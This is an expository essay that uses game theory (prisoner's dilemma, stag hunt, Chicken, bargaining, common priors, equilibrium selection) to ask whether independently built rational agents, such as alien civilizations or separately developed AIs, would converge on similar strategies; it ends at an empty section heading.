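# Would independently built rational agents converge on similar strategies in cooperation and conflict?

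## The question and the four games used to answer it

The question is whether independently built rational agents would reach similar strategies when they cooperate, bargain, threaten each other or meet for the first time. Agents are independently built if they share no design or history and have never communicated, such as two species from different stars or two machine intelligences from unconnected developers. An agent is rational if it chooses whatever maximizes its expected utility given its beliefs. It can value anything, so an agent that wants every planet covered in moss can be as rational as any other. Game theory applies to such agents because it is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out in a 1944 book, and economists, biologists and military strategists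 have since applied it to markets, animal behaviour and arms races.

At least one research proposal already depends on the answer. SpaceWar's *Could game theory help discover intelligent alien life* describes how Dr Kerins treats the search for signals from other civilizations as a coordination game, in which two players cannot talk and win only together. He would look first at planets from which an observer could tell that Earth may be inhabited, since both sides can use game theory to find the best strategy. This works only if both sides have the same theory and draw the same recommendation from it.

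There are two broad answers to this question. The convergence view is that reason and shared constraints push all capable agents toward the same strategies. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, expected aliens to think as humans do because every problem-solver faces limits on space, time and materials, though he called his own arguments "very weak". *Alien Axiology*, a forum essay, makes a much stronger claim. It expects cooperation to appear wherever intelligence does, as reliably as eyes, which by its count have evolved independently more than a hundred times. The essay argues that a species that dominates weaker ones has no protection against a more intelligent species that would dominate it in turn. It holds that such a species always exists in an infinite universe, so the Nash equilibrium (roughly, the arrangement from which nobody gains by departing alone) is to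 refuse to abuse power. The essay extends this argument to artificial general intelligences. Its biological evidence supports convergence less than it appears to, because much of it concerns cooperation within a species, whose members share a design and a history, and the rest concerns animals that share a planet.

On the divergence view, civilizations would agree far more about physics, chemistry and evolution than about how rational players play games. Game theorists solve a game by adopting criteria for what counts as a solution. No list of criteria is obviously correct and complete, and any reasonable list gives a strange result in some game. Human philosophers have not settled whether it is rational to choose as game theory prescribes, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists as a philosophical issue.

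Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided the players may randomize. This theorem is presumably as universal as arithmetic. The real disagreement is over whether an agent ought to play its part in an equilibrium, and in which one if there are several.

### Three meanings of convergence

A prediction that two agents will converge can mean any of three things. The agents may follow the same rule, meaning they decide by the same procedure. They may show the same behaviour, whatever procedure each uses. Or they may show compatible behaviour, meaning their actions fit together.

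If two drivers race toward each other on a narrow road and both follow the rule "never swerve", they behave the same way and crash. If one of them swerves, they behave differently and both live. The same rule can also produce different behaviour. Two hikers who have lost each other, and who both follow the rule "go where the other will expect me", end up on different peaks if their expectations differ. Different rules can also produce the same behaviour. One merchant keeps a contract because she fears a lawsuit, another because he gave his word, and nobody can tell them apart until they trade somewhere without courts.

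Evidence that two agents are alike does not by itself show that they will cooperate. That inference needs a separate argument, which will depend on the game.

### Strategies, best replies and equilibrium

*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff to every player for each combination of strategies. A strategy may be a single act or a complete plan for every situation that could arise in the game. A player may also randomize over strategies, which is called a mixed strategy. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that each player acts independently, without collaboration or communication, an assumption that fits strangers well.

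A payoff is a utility, a number measuring how much the player wants an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the player multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility. A one-in-four chance of 8, with 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.25 × 8 = 2, so a rational agent would prefer a guaranteed 3.

A best reply is a strategy with the highest expected utility given what the player believes the others will do. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do. It weakly dominates if it never does worse and sometimes does better. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest, so no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and the definition does not explain how they would reach one.

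These concepts can lead to conflicting advice. Suppose two players secretly write down any number from 0 to 100, fractions included. Whoever writes the lower number receives that amount and the other receives nothing. In a tie, both receive nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to write 0, because against any higher number a player does best by going slightly under it. But writing 0 always earns nothing, while writing 10 never earns less and sometimes earns 10, so 10 weakly dominates 0. A civilization whose theorists insisted on equilibrium would therefore recommend 0, while one whose theorists ruled out weakly dominated choices would forbid it. Neither would have made a mathematical mistake, so the game is a clear example in favor of the divergence view.

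### Utility has no natural zero or unit

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived utility from assumptions about one agent's preferences. The agent can rank any two prospects. The ranking is transitive: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It has no jumps, and equally good prospects can replace each other inside a gamble. For any such agent there is a utility function *u* that ranks prospects as the agent does and obeys

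*u*(*p*A + (1 − *p*)B) = *p* *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) *u*(B),

where the expression on the left stands for a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and B otherwise. The function is not unique. If *u* fits the agent, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*.

An agent's payoffs can be converted to a different scale without changing what they represent, just as temperatures can be converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by ten and adding seven gives 57, 37, 17 and 7, but leaves every preference and best reply unchanged. Because each agent's scale can be changed separately, saying that one agent gains more from a deal than the other is meaningless without a further assumption that relates the two scales. Nash set the zero at the outcome in which the two bargainers fail to cooperate, but left the unit arbitrary.

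Two humans can roughly compare their gains because they have similar bodies and lead similar lives. Independently built agents lack these similarities, so anyone who predicts that they would settle on equal gains, or on the greatest total benefit, needs to explain how to measure their gains on a common scale.

### The four games

Four small games cover most of the question. In each table, one agent chooses the row and the other chooses the column. They choose at the same time and play only once. The row agent's payoff is listed first.

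In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. It therefore strictly dominates cooperation, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both agents would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, and no step of the argument compares one player's payoffs with the other's. If the convergence view holds anywhere, it should hold here, between strangers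 who know nothing about each other.

The game's history contains an early warning about evidence. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and the colleagues did not simply defect throughout. Nash, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, answered that play over a hundred rounds does not show what would be rational in a single one. (For repeated play one more property of the numbers matters. Agents who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.)

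The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave it these payoffs:

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so both matching pairs are equilibria, and, as Skyrms stresses, the rational choice depends on what a hunter believes the other will do. If she thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 4*p* from Stag and 3 from Hare, so Stag is better only when *p* exceeds 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets *p* at one half, expects 2 from Stag and hunts hare instead. In this game, the hunters' choices are compatible only when they are the same. But two perfectly rational hunters with different beliefs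 may choose differently, and then the one who hunts stag gets nothing.

The two drivers are playing Chicken. A confrontation between armed powers is also a game of Chicken when war is the worst result for both.

| Chicken | Other yields | Other holds |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Hold | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The best reply to Hold is Yield (2 against 0), and the best reply to Yield is Hold (4 against 3). Each agent therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses, which makes similarity a problem in this game. In each equilibrium without randomization, one agent holds and the other yields. *Evolutionary Game Theory and the Rationalist-Behaviorist Controversy* treats the game's equilibria as equally rational, with no way for the agents to reason their way to one of them. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents follow the same rule, holding with probability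 1/3. Against an opponent who follows this rule, Hold (4 × 2/3) and Yield (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) are both worth 8/3, so neither agent can do better by changing strategy. However, both agents still hold, and get 0, in one encounter out of nine.

In the division game, two agents have 100 units of something to split, and each names a demand. If the demands fit within 100, each agent gets what it asked for. If they do not, both get nothing. Three possible demands are enough to show the pattern:

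| Division | Other demands 30 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Demand 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Demand 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium, since an agent that asked for more would get nothing and an agent that asked for less would give units away. A 99-1 split is therefore an equilibrium, as is a 50-50 split. The 50-50 split, which looks obvious to most people, is even only in units of the good. Without a common scale of utility, we cannot say whether 50 units are worth as much to one agent as to the other. Nash assumed in his treatment of bargaining that the two sides are highly rational, equal in bargaining skill and fully informed about each other's preferences. Two strangers could easily meet the first condition but not the other two.

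### The order of checks

Mailath (1998), writing about evolutionary game theory, separates the question of whether agents play Nash equilibria at all from the question of which one they play if they do. The second question matters because the equilibria of a single game often have very different properties. An encyclopedia article, *Game Theory*, adds that players can predict a specific equilibrium only if they have enough information to infer each other's choices. Theorists usually meet this condition by assuming that the structure of the game and the rationality of the players are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Someone judging a claim of convergence can build on these points in the following order.

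1. Settle whether the claim is about the same rule, the same behaviour or compatible behaviour.
2. Write down the game: who the players are, what they can do, what they get, whether they meet once or many times, and how much of this each of them knows. *Alien Axiology* already runs into difficulty here. The essay invokes a Nash equilibrium without giving payoffs, and its deterrent works only if the stronger newcomer finds out how the weaker species treated others and acts on it.
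3. See whether rationality alone leaves each agent a single strategy, as it seems to in the prisoner's dilemma.
4. If several equilibria remain, look for something that would lead both agents to the same one although they have no shared past.
5. Ask what repetition, learning or selection would have taught each agent before the encounter.
6. Ask whether an agent's own choice is evidence about the other's. This can reopen even the prisoner's dilemma, because the dominance argument holds the other's choice fixed while the agent compares its options.
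7. Find out whether the agents can read each other's programs before they act.
8. Put the particular case through these checks, whether it is a bargain, a threat or a first contact, and compare the prediction with how separately built agents play wherever anyone has observed them.

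## Check what rationality alone settles

Convergence is easiest to defend in games where an agent can find its best choice without guessing what the other will do. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is one such game because defection strictly dominates cooperation. As long as neither agent's choice depends on the other's, two rational strangers would both defect, and each would do so even if it thought the other was irrational.

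Two-player zero-sum games are nearly as good. Whatever one agent gains in such a game, the other loses, so their payoffs always add up to zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a single value, *v*. One agent has a strategy, randomized if necessary, that earns it at least *v* on average whatever the other does, and the other has a strategy that holds it to *v*. If *u*(*s*, *t*) is the first agent's expected payoff when it plays *s* and the other plays *t*, then

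maxₛ minₜ *u*(*s*, *t*) = minₜ maxₛ *u*(*s*, *t*) = *v*.

This is the minimax theorem. Each agent may have several optimal strategies, but any optimal strategy for one agent forms a Nash equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other, always with value *v*. Two civilizations could therefore choose their optimal strategies independently and still be in equilibrium.

In matching pennies, for example, two agents each show one side of a coin, and the matcher wins 1 from the other if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability *p*, its expected payoff is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 against heads and 1 − 2*p* against tails. One of these is negative unless *p* is 1/2, when both are zero, so only an even toss guarantees that the matcher does not lose on average. The same calculation holds for its opponent, so the value of the game is 0.

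Even here, the agents converge on what they can guarantee, but not necessarily on what they do. A matcher who thinks the other will show heads 60 percent of the time expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from heads, and should show heads every time. The theorem also covers few of the encounters at issue, because it requires the agents' preferences to be exactly opposed. A single outcome that both dislike, such as mutual ruin, breaks that condition, as does a trade that both would welcome.

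### What survives when both know that both are rational

In most games an agent has to guess what the other player will do. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how far rationality limits these guesses. A strategy is justifiable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other player. It is rationalizable if it is a best reply to a belief that gives weight only to strategies that are justifiable for the other player, by beliefs that in turn give weight only to justifiable strategies, and so on without end. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel's *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* cites formal proofs that rationalizability is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality.

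With two players, one can find the rationalizable strategies by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones (including any that a randomized strategy dominates). Suppose two colonies pump water from the same aquifer. A colony that pumps *x* units while the other pumps *y* gets *x*(6 − *x* − *y*), because pumping lowers the water for both. If each can pump 1, 2 or 4 units, the payoffs are:

| Aquifer | Other pumps 1 | Other pumps 2 | Other pumps 4 |
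|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 | 4, 4 | 3, 6 | 1, 4 |
| Pump 2 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Pump 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | −8, −8 |

Pumping 4 always earns less than pumping 2 (4 instead of 6, 0 instead of 4, −8 instead of 0), so no rational colony does it, whatever it believes. Pumping 1 is harder to rule out, because it is the best choice for a colony that is sure the other will pump 4. But a colony that knows its neighbour's payoffs and knows that its neighbour is rational can rule out the neighbour pumping 4. Against the neighbour's remaining options, pumping 2 earns more than pumping 1 (6 instead of 4, 4 instead of 3), so both colonies pump 2.

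Deleting 4 required only rationality. Deleting 1 required knowing how the other colony thinks and what it needs. If the neighbours might be creatures that thrive in dry mud, a cautious colony could have good reason to pump 1. Longer chains of deletion require more layers of knowledge about what the other player knows, what it knows about what you know, and so on.

In Chicken and the stag hunt, no strategy can be deleted, because each is a best reply to one of the other agent's strategies. All of them are therefore rationalizable, as are all three demands in the division game. Two drivers in Chicken can crash even when both are rational and this is common knowledge. Each holds because it expects the other to yield, and it expects that because it thinks the other expects it to hold.

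Bernheim gives an example in which this problem remains even though the game has only one equilibrium. Players A and B have four strategies each, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose their second. Yet A can justify its first strategy by expecting B's third. B would choose its third if it expected A's third, A would choose its third if it expected B's first, and B would choose its first if it expected A's first, which brings the reasoning back to where it started. If the players keep to their first and third strategies and outguess each other equally often, their average payoff is 3.5 each, compared with 3 at the equilibrium. Bernheim treats the expectation that an opponent will play the equilibrium as a psychological hypothesis, which may be plausible in some games but is not required by rationality.

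Pearce's version is somewhat less permissive. When players move in sequence, what they learn during the game can rule out some unreasonable strategies. More are ruled out if the players know each other to be cautious as well as rational, but strangers would have to know about that caution too.

### What it takes to reach an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players would have to know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. They started with a simple case in which each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. Their choices then form an equilibrium almost by definition, but this assumes that the players can already predict each other.

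Aumann and Brandenburger's main results assume that players know each other's conjectures rather than each other's choices. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities it assigns to what the others will do, and knowing something means giving it probability 1. In a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both payoff functions, the other's conjecture and that the other is rational, even if none of this is common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger call the players Rowena and Colin. Since Colin knows Rowena's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that she is rational, any act he thinks she might choose must be a best reply to her conjecture. The same holds for any act Rowena thinks Colin might choose. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

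Under these conditions, the agents' conjectures are in equilibrium, but their actions may not be. If each driver in Chicken believes that the other will hold with probability 1/3, both are indifferent between holding and yielding, so they can meet all the conditions and still both hold.

Three or more players need much more to guarantee an equilibrium. They must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which weaker conditions fail. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, can take a safe 2 or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, and Matt thinks the same of both. In equilibrium their choices would be independent,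 so the bet would be worth only 1.5 and Matt would take the safe 2. But Matt thinks their choices are correlated and the coins will match with probability 3/4, so he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. All three share a prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and each knows the others' conjectures, but the outcome is not an equilibrium because those conjectures are not common knowledge.

Strangers might meet the rationality condition to some extent, since the builders of a working starship are presumably competent at pursuing something. A starship is weaker evidence of what they are pursuing, and hence of their payoffs. Conjectures are the hardest to know. Aumann and Brandenburger acknowledge this difficulty and give the example of a car buyer who knows a salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. Those statistics draw on a long record of people buying cars, and nobody has a comparable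 record for a species we have never met.

Strangers may still reach an equilibrium, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players may, as Aumann and Brandenburger put it, "blunder" into one. But to predict that strangers will reach one, we need some reason beyond their rationality.

### Whether rational strangers share a prior

The common prior comes from John Harsanyi, an economist who in 1967 and 1968 extended game theory to players who do not know each other's payoffs. He gave each player a type, which fixes what it wants and believes, and supposed that chance draws all the types from one probability distribution that everyone knows. Each player sees its own type and estimates the others' using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. This turns games between strangers into ordinary games with Nash equilibria. The philosophical case for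 the assumption is that rational agents with the same information would have no reason to believe different things, so any difference in their beliefs must come from a difference in information.

Under Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, two agents with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to the same event. Suppose it were common knowledge that one astronomer gives a signal a 0.7 chance of being artificial and another gives it 0.4. There is a smallest set of possibilities that they commonly know contains the truth. Everywhere in that set, the first astronomer's evidence leads her to 0.7, so the average of her probabilities over the set, weighted by her prior, is 0.7. The same reasoning gives an average of 0.4 for her colleague. A shared prior would give only one average, so this common knowledge is possible only if their priors differ.

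The theorem would give strong reason to expect convergence if its assumptions held. One assumption is full common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that agents with a common prior can still disagree when each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on to any finite depth. The common prior is the more doubtful assumption.

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let each person have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, on which much of the field relies, derives both separately for each decision maker, and nothing in it forces two agents to start with the same probabilities. For example, two hunters might watch the same four strangers, three of whom hunt stag and one hare. If one hunter began as if she had already seen one stag hunter and one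 hare hunter, she now expects a stranger to hunt stag with probability 4/6. If the other began as if he had seen nine stag hunters and one hare hunter, he expects it with probability 12/14. Suppose hunting stag is worthwhile only when this probability is above 3/4. When the two meet, she hunts hare, while he hunts stag and gets nothing, even though both updated correctly on the same evidence. A long enough shared record would make their different starting points matter little, but agents meeting for the first time do not have one.

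Aumann defended the assumption of a common prior. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), he showed that rational players with a common prior behave as though they were following a shared signal, like drivers at a traffic light, and that none of them gains by departing from it. He argued that this kind of equilibrium is unavoidable for anyone who takes a Bayesian view of the world. Faruk Gul disputes this in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. He argues that if the prior only describes what players now believe about each other, there was never a stage at which they held it, so assuming that they shared it means nothing. If there was such a stage, Gul finds both the common prior and the idea of having beliefs about one's own future acts problematic. The objection is especially serious for agents with separate origins, because they never had the same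 information.

Hanson (2006) gives a better argument for common priors, concluding that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. An agent that learned it was an optimist only because of an accident in its design, for example, would have trouble treating its optimism as evidence about the world. This might well bring some agents with separate histories closer together, but only after they agreed about how each of them came to have its prior, which is already a lot to agree on. Hedoin proposes basing the common prior on symmetric reasoning instead, but similar reasoning is one of the things that a claim of convergence is supposed to establish.

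Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, shows that among all the combinations of beliefs players could hold about each other, those that fit a common prior have measure zero, just as a line has no area within a square. This result doesn't give the probability that two actual strangers' beliefs would fit a common prior, because some process might align them, but there would have to be such a process. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* stresses that giving up the common prior does not make every outcome possible. Dominated strategies, for example, remain irrational under any prior.

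### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

When strangers interact repeatedly, an agent that defects in one round can suffer for it in later ones. But a well-known argument called backward induction suggests that this won't sustain cooperation if both agents know there will be exactly ten rounds. Defection in round ten can't be punished later, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning carries back to round one. Each agent ends with 10 points, where steady cooperation would have brought 30.

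The argument requires more beliefs about the other agent with each step back from the last round. Defecting in round ten requires only rationality. To be sure that its choice in round nine won't affect what the other does in round ten, an agent must also believe that the other will be rational then. In round eight, it must believe that the other believes this of it, and by round one there are nine layers of belief.

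A small doubt about the other agent is enough to break the chain. Suppose an agent thinks the other probably defects every time but might be playing tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round. The agent could cooperate until the other defects or the last round arrives, and defect from then on. Against a constant defector, it would score 1 point less than by always defecting, because it gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round. Against tit for tat, it would score 32 (nine 3s and a final 5), while always defecting would score 14 (a 5 and then nine 1s). Since the possible gain is 18 points and the possible loss is 1, this plan has a higher expected score than always defecting if the chance of tit for tat exceeds 1 in 19.

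A rational opponent can see this too, and has a reason to pass for a tit-for-tat player. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) models this situation. In the model, a rational player who defects without provocation reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and both sides defect from then on. While enough rounds remain, it does better to imitate tit for tat. This puts an upper bound on the number of rounds in which anyone defects, and the bound depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. However, the bound is too loose to settle a ten-round game. With the payoffs used here and a doubt of one in ten, the formula excludes defection only while more than 63 rounds remain, and only in equilibria that the players could not jointly improve on.

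Rational players can cooperate even when neither doubts the other's rationality, as long as that rationality is not common knowledge. Suppose Row is an ordinary rational player and Column knows it, but Row is not certain that Column knows. Row will still imitate tit for tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column will play along because the pretence benefits them both. Kreps and colleagues show that the same reasoning works with further layers of uncertainty about what each player knows.

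This does not mean that rational agents would converge on cooperation instead. Kreps and colleagues call for the "right kind" of incomplete information. If each player suspects only that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, some equilibria have long cooperation and others have none. Doubt about the number of rounds allows an even wider range of outcomes. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of that number makes cooperation possible, along with nearly any other feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model in experiments and report that it appears to predict behaviour well. But their subjects were people, who come to the game with similar ideas of what other people are like.

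### A test for claims of convergence

We can test how much of a claim rests on rationality by keeping each agent's payoffs fixed and changing only what it believes about the other. Advice that stays the same follows from rationality. If the advice changes, it depends on a belief, and the person making the claim has to explain how two independently built agents both came to hold it. In the ten-round game, defecting in the last round is rational whatever an agent believes about the other, but defecting in the first round is rational only under some beliefs.

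The claim in *Alien Axiology* that advanced species will refuse to dominate weaker ones also fails. Suppose a civilization gains 10 from domination but loses 100 if it later meets a stronger species that punishes it for this. A civilization that puts the chance of such an encounter at 20 percent will abstain, while one that puts it at 5 percent will dominate. Both can be perfectly rational and know the same game theory, but they disagree about how likely the encounter is.

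## Find which of several equilibria each agent would choose

Rational agents could play either equilibrium in the stag hunt, any of three in Chicken, or any of a great many in the division game. Anyone who claims that independently built agents would converge in such games needs a rule for choosing among equilibria and a reason to think that both agents would use it. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

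### One rational solution for every game

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made the most ambitious attempt at such a rule in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme 2002) traces their theory to three requirements. The theory must recommend exactly one strategy to each player, no player may gain by being the only one to depart from the recommendation, and the recommendation must depend only on the mathematical structure of the game. The last requirement would suit two civilizations that are strangers to each other, because that structure may be all they have in common. If only one theory could meet all three requirements, reasoning alone might lead them to the same equilibrium.

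Harsanyi and Selten compared equilibria in two ways. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. It risk-dominates another if it is the safer choice for players who are unsure which of the two the others will play. In the stag hunt, different equilibria meet these criteria. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant, since each hunter gets 4 instead of the 3 from hunting hare. But a hunter does better on average by choosing stag only if the other does so with probability above 3/4, which makes the equilibrium where both hunt hare risk-dominant.

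In a game with two players and two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by departing from it alone. Departing from mutual stag hunting costs each hunter 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1. Departing from mutual hare hunting costs each 3 − 0 = 3, so the product is 9, and mutual hare hunting is risk-dominant. The comparison doesn't require a common scale of utility, because multiplying one hunter's payoffs by ten multiplies both products by ten and leaves the larger one larger.

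Harsanyi and Selten also described how players might reason their way to this result. Each hunter first supposes that the other already knows which equilibrium is the solution, and gives some probability *z* to its being mutual stag hunting. One hunter will hunt stag if her *z* is above 3/4. The other doesn't know her *z* and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so he expects her to hunt stag with probability 1/4. Stag is then worth 1 to him and Hare 3, so he plans to hunt hare, and by the same reasoning so does she. In the next step, called the tracing procedure, the hunters gradually give more weight to each other's actual plans and less to their first guesses, until plans and expectations agree. Here the plans never change, because Hare is already each hunter's best reply to the other's plan.

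In the 1988 theory, however, payoff dominance took priority, so Harsanyi and Selten recommended Stag. Van Damme finds their arguments for this unconvincing, and they had doubts themselves. Robert Aumann had argued that players could not create the necessary trust even by talking beforehand. Suppose a player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag, but only 2 if both hunt hare. She then wants the other to hunt stag whatever she plans to do, so her promise to hunt stag gives him no evidence that she will. Harsanyi and Selten conceded in a postscript that players could not be expected to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless payoff dominance was part of their idea of rationality from the start. Civilizations might differ on whether to include it.

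A change in payoffs can also switch which equilibrium is payoff-dominant without giving either agent a reason to act differently. Suppose someone pays each hunter a bonus of 2 whenever the other one hunts hare. Mutual hare hunting now pays 5 each and mutual stag hunting still pays 4 each, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium switches from Stag to Hare. But a hunter's own choice doesn't affect her bonus, so the advantage of Stag over Hare is the same as before, whatever she believes the other will do.

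Harsanyi later changed his mind about how to select an equilibrium. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses this to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one. Van Damme reports that Harsanyi also proposed to stop comparing payoffs between equilibria, which removes the argument for Stag. Selten published his own measure of risk in the same year, for a restricted class of games. It agrees with risk dominance in games with two players and two strategies each, but not always in larger games.

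Harsanyi and Selten had published together since 1972 and knew each other's arguments well, yet they did not settle on one rule. Their disagreement seriously weakens the case that theorists on different planets would find the same one. Their views were closer in the smallest games, where a careful outsider could plausibly arrive at risk dominance too.

A theorem by Henk Norde and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that there is a single correct rule for choosing among equilibria. It concerns theories that recommend something in every game, recommend that a lone player maximize its payoff, and are consistent. A theory is consistent if, when some players are committed to following its recommendation, its recommendation to the rest is still a solution of the smaller game they are left with. Norde and colleagues showed that one can add players to the stag hunt so that the larger game has only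 one equilibrium, in which the original hunters both hunt hare. Once the added players are committed to their parts, the hunters are back in the stag hunt, so a consistent theory must accept mutual hare hunting as a solution there. The same construction works for mutual stag hunting. A theory that meets all three conditions must therefore accept every Nash equilibrium, and any theory that selects just one must violate at least one of these conditions.

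### Slight doubt about the payoffs

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) argues for risk dominance without using Harsanyi and Selten's requirements. It studies players who observe the payoffs with small errors, and shows that in games with two players and two strategies, deleting dominated strategies step by step leaves only the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink toward zero.

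A version of the stag hunt shows how this works. Suppose a hare is worth *x* instead of 3, and both hunters know that *x* is equally likely to be any value from −1 to 5. The value could be negative, for example, if the hare is diseased. Each hunter estimates *x* with a small error of her own.

1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 expects more from a hare than a stag could ever bring, so she hunts hare.
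2. A hunter whose estimate is 4 knows that the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower than hers. He therefore hunts hare with probability at least 1/2, and Stag is worth at most 2 to her. She hunts hare too, and so does a hunter with a slightly lower estimate.
3. This makes Hare the only reasonable choice over a wider range, and the argument can be repeated from the new boundary. It stops at an estimate of 2, where Stag is worth 4 × 1/2 = 2 and Hare is worth the same.
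4. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag, and the same reasoning works upward from there until it also reaches 2.

Hunters therefore hunt stag when they estimate that a hare is worth less than 2, and hare when they estimate that it is worth more. In the original game a hare is worth 3, so if the errors in their estimates are small, both hunt hare, even though each is sure that both would do better hunting stag. Each worries that the other worries, and so on, that a hare might be worth so much that hunting stag would be foolish.

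Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, extend this reasoning to games with more strategies. For each equilibrium, they ask how sure a player must be that the others will play their part for playing its own to be a best reply. The required probability is 1/4 for Hare and 3/4 for Stag. An equilibrium is the only one selected if this probability is low enough compared with the belief potential, which is roughly how far a belief about a few remote cases spreads through the players' beliefs about each other. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe risk dominance in small games more simply, as roughly the best reply of a player who considers everything the other might do equally likely.

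The theorem relies on the hunters agreeing about which values *x* could take and how their errors arise, and on all of this being common knowledge. Strangers are also bound to be unsure about each other's payoffs, but they might have no agreed list of possible games, and their doubts about each other may be large. They could still hunt hare out of caution, but that would not follow from the theorem.

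With more than two players, the rules for measuring risk can also select different equilibria. Van Damme describes a stag hunt in which a player who joins the hunt gets 1 if everyone else joins and 0 otherwise, while a player who stays out gets a fixed amount *x*. With *n* players, the tracing procedure selects the hunt if (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than *x*, whereas slight doubt about the payoffs selects it only if *x* is below 1/*n*. For two players, both conditions require *x* to be below 1/2. For three players and *x* = 0.35, the tracing procedure selects the hunt, since 0.65² ≈ 0.42 is greater than 0.35, but slight doubt selects staying out, since 0.35 is above 1/3. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that in a wide class of games with many players and strategies, small errors in observing the payoffs still leave each player with one strategy,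 but which one can depend on fine details of the errors.

People do not reliably follow either criterion. In the experiment in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of the subjects chose the strategy for it. We therefore can't safely predict an agent's choice even when both criteria agree, though the experiment doesn't show what ideally rational agents would do.

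### Agents that cannot tell their roles apart

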